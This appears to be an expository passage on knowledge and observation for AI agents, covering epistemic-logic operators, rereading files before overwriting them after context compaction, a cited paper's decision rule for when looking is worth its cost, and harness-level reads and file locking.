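Barrière and colleagues prove that when there are at least two ways of observing, the operator lets the logic express properties it otherwise couldn't. For one agent, their bound on checking time is exponential in the size of the model and the formula, but only proportional to the number of ways of observing. For several agents, they assume that everyone notices each switch. If Alice could secretly gain access to a file, Bob might have a false belief about what she knows, which K does not allow.

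### Looking again before acting

An agent can often make up for a short memory by rereading the file just before the overwrite. In the draft example, this would restore the status after compaction and reveal the colleague's change. Rereading works only when the agent can still observe the relevant fact. The shuttle can't look again at a signal it passed ten steps earlier, and an agent that has lost a user's approval has to find a reliable record of it or ask again.

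*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) calls such steps epistemic actions, a term from cognitive science for actions that improve the basis for a later choice. For example, turning a whole Rubik's cube to see a hidden face makes it easier to choose the next move, though it brings the puzzle no closer to being solved. An agent can acquire missing evidence, put existing evidence into a more useful form, or change something in a system and observe the response. The paper argues for designing agents around these abilities and reports no experiments.

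To decide whether to look, Liu and colleagues use a standard rule from decision theory. The agent chooses the epistemic action e with the highest value of:

expected value of the later decision after e − cost of e

The rule treats acting at once as an option with no cost. Suppose overwriting a final version would do $500 of damage, reading the file costs one cent, and the agent will leave the file alone if it is final. Reading is then worthwhile if the chance that the file is final is above one in 50,000. Below that, an agent following the rule overwrites the file without looking, even though it does not know φ. The know-before-acting requirement does not allow this trade-off. Liu and colleagues note that a designer can treat safety as a constraint instead of a cost, which would suit this requirement better.

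Extra observations can take time and money, and Liu and colleagues point out that they may also expose private data and that a probe can change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Repeated reading also fills the context. Twenty files of 5,000 tokens each take up 100,000 tokens, which could trigger another compaction and remove the first files before the agent has finished with the last.

The agent also has to notice that it needs to look. After compaction, it may have a fluent summary and no sign that the file's status is missing. Liu and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing agents explicitly told to take an epistemic action with agents that can take the same action but are not told to. An engineer who does not want to rely on the agent's judgement can have the harness read the file before every overwrite.

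Even then, the colleague might change the file after the last read. The harness can prevent this by locking the file before reading it and unlocking it after the overwrite, but then the colleague has to wait whenever the agent is working on the file.
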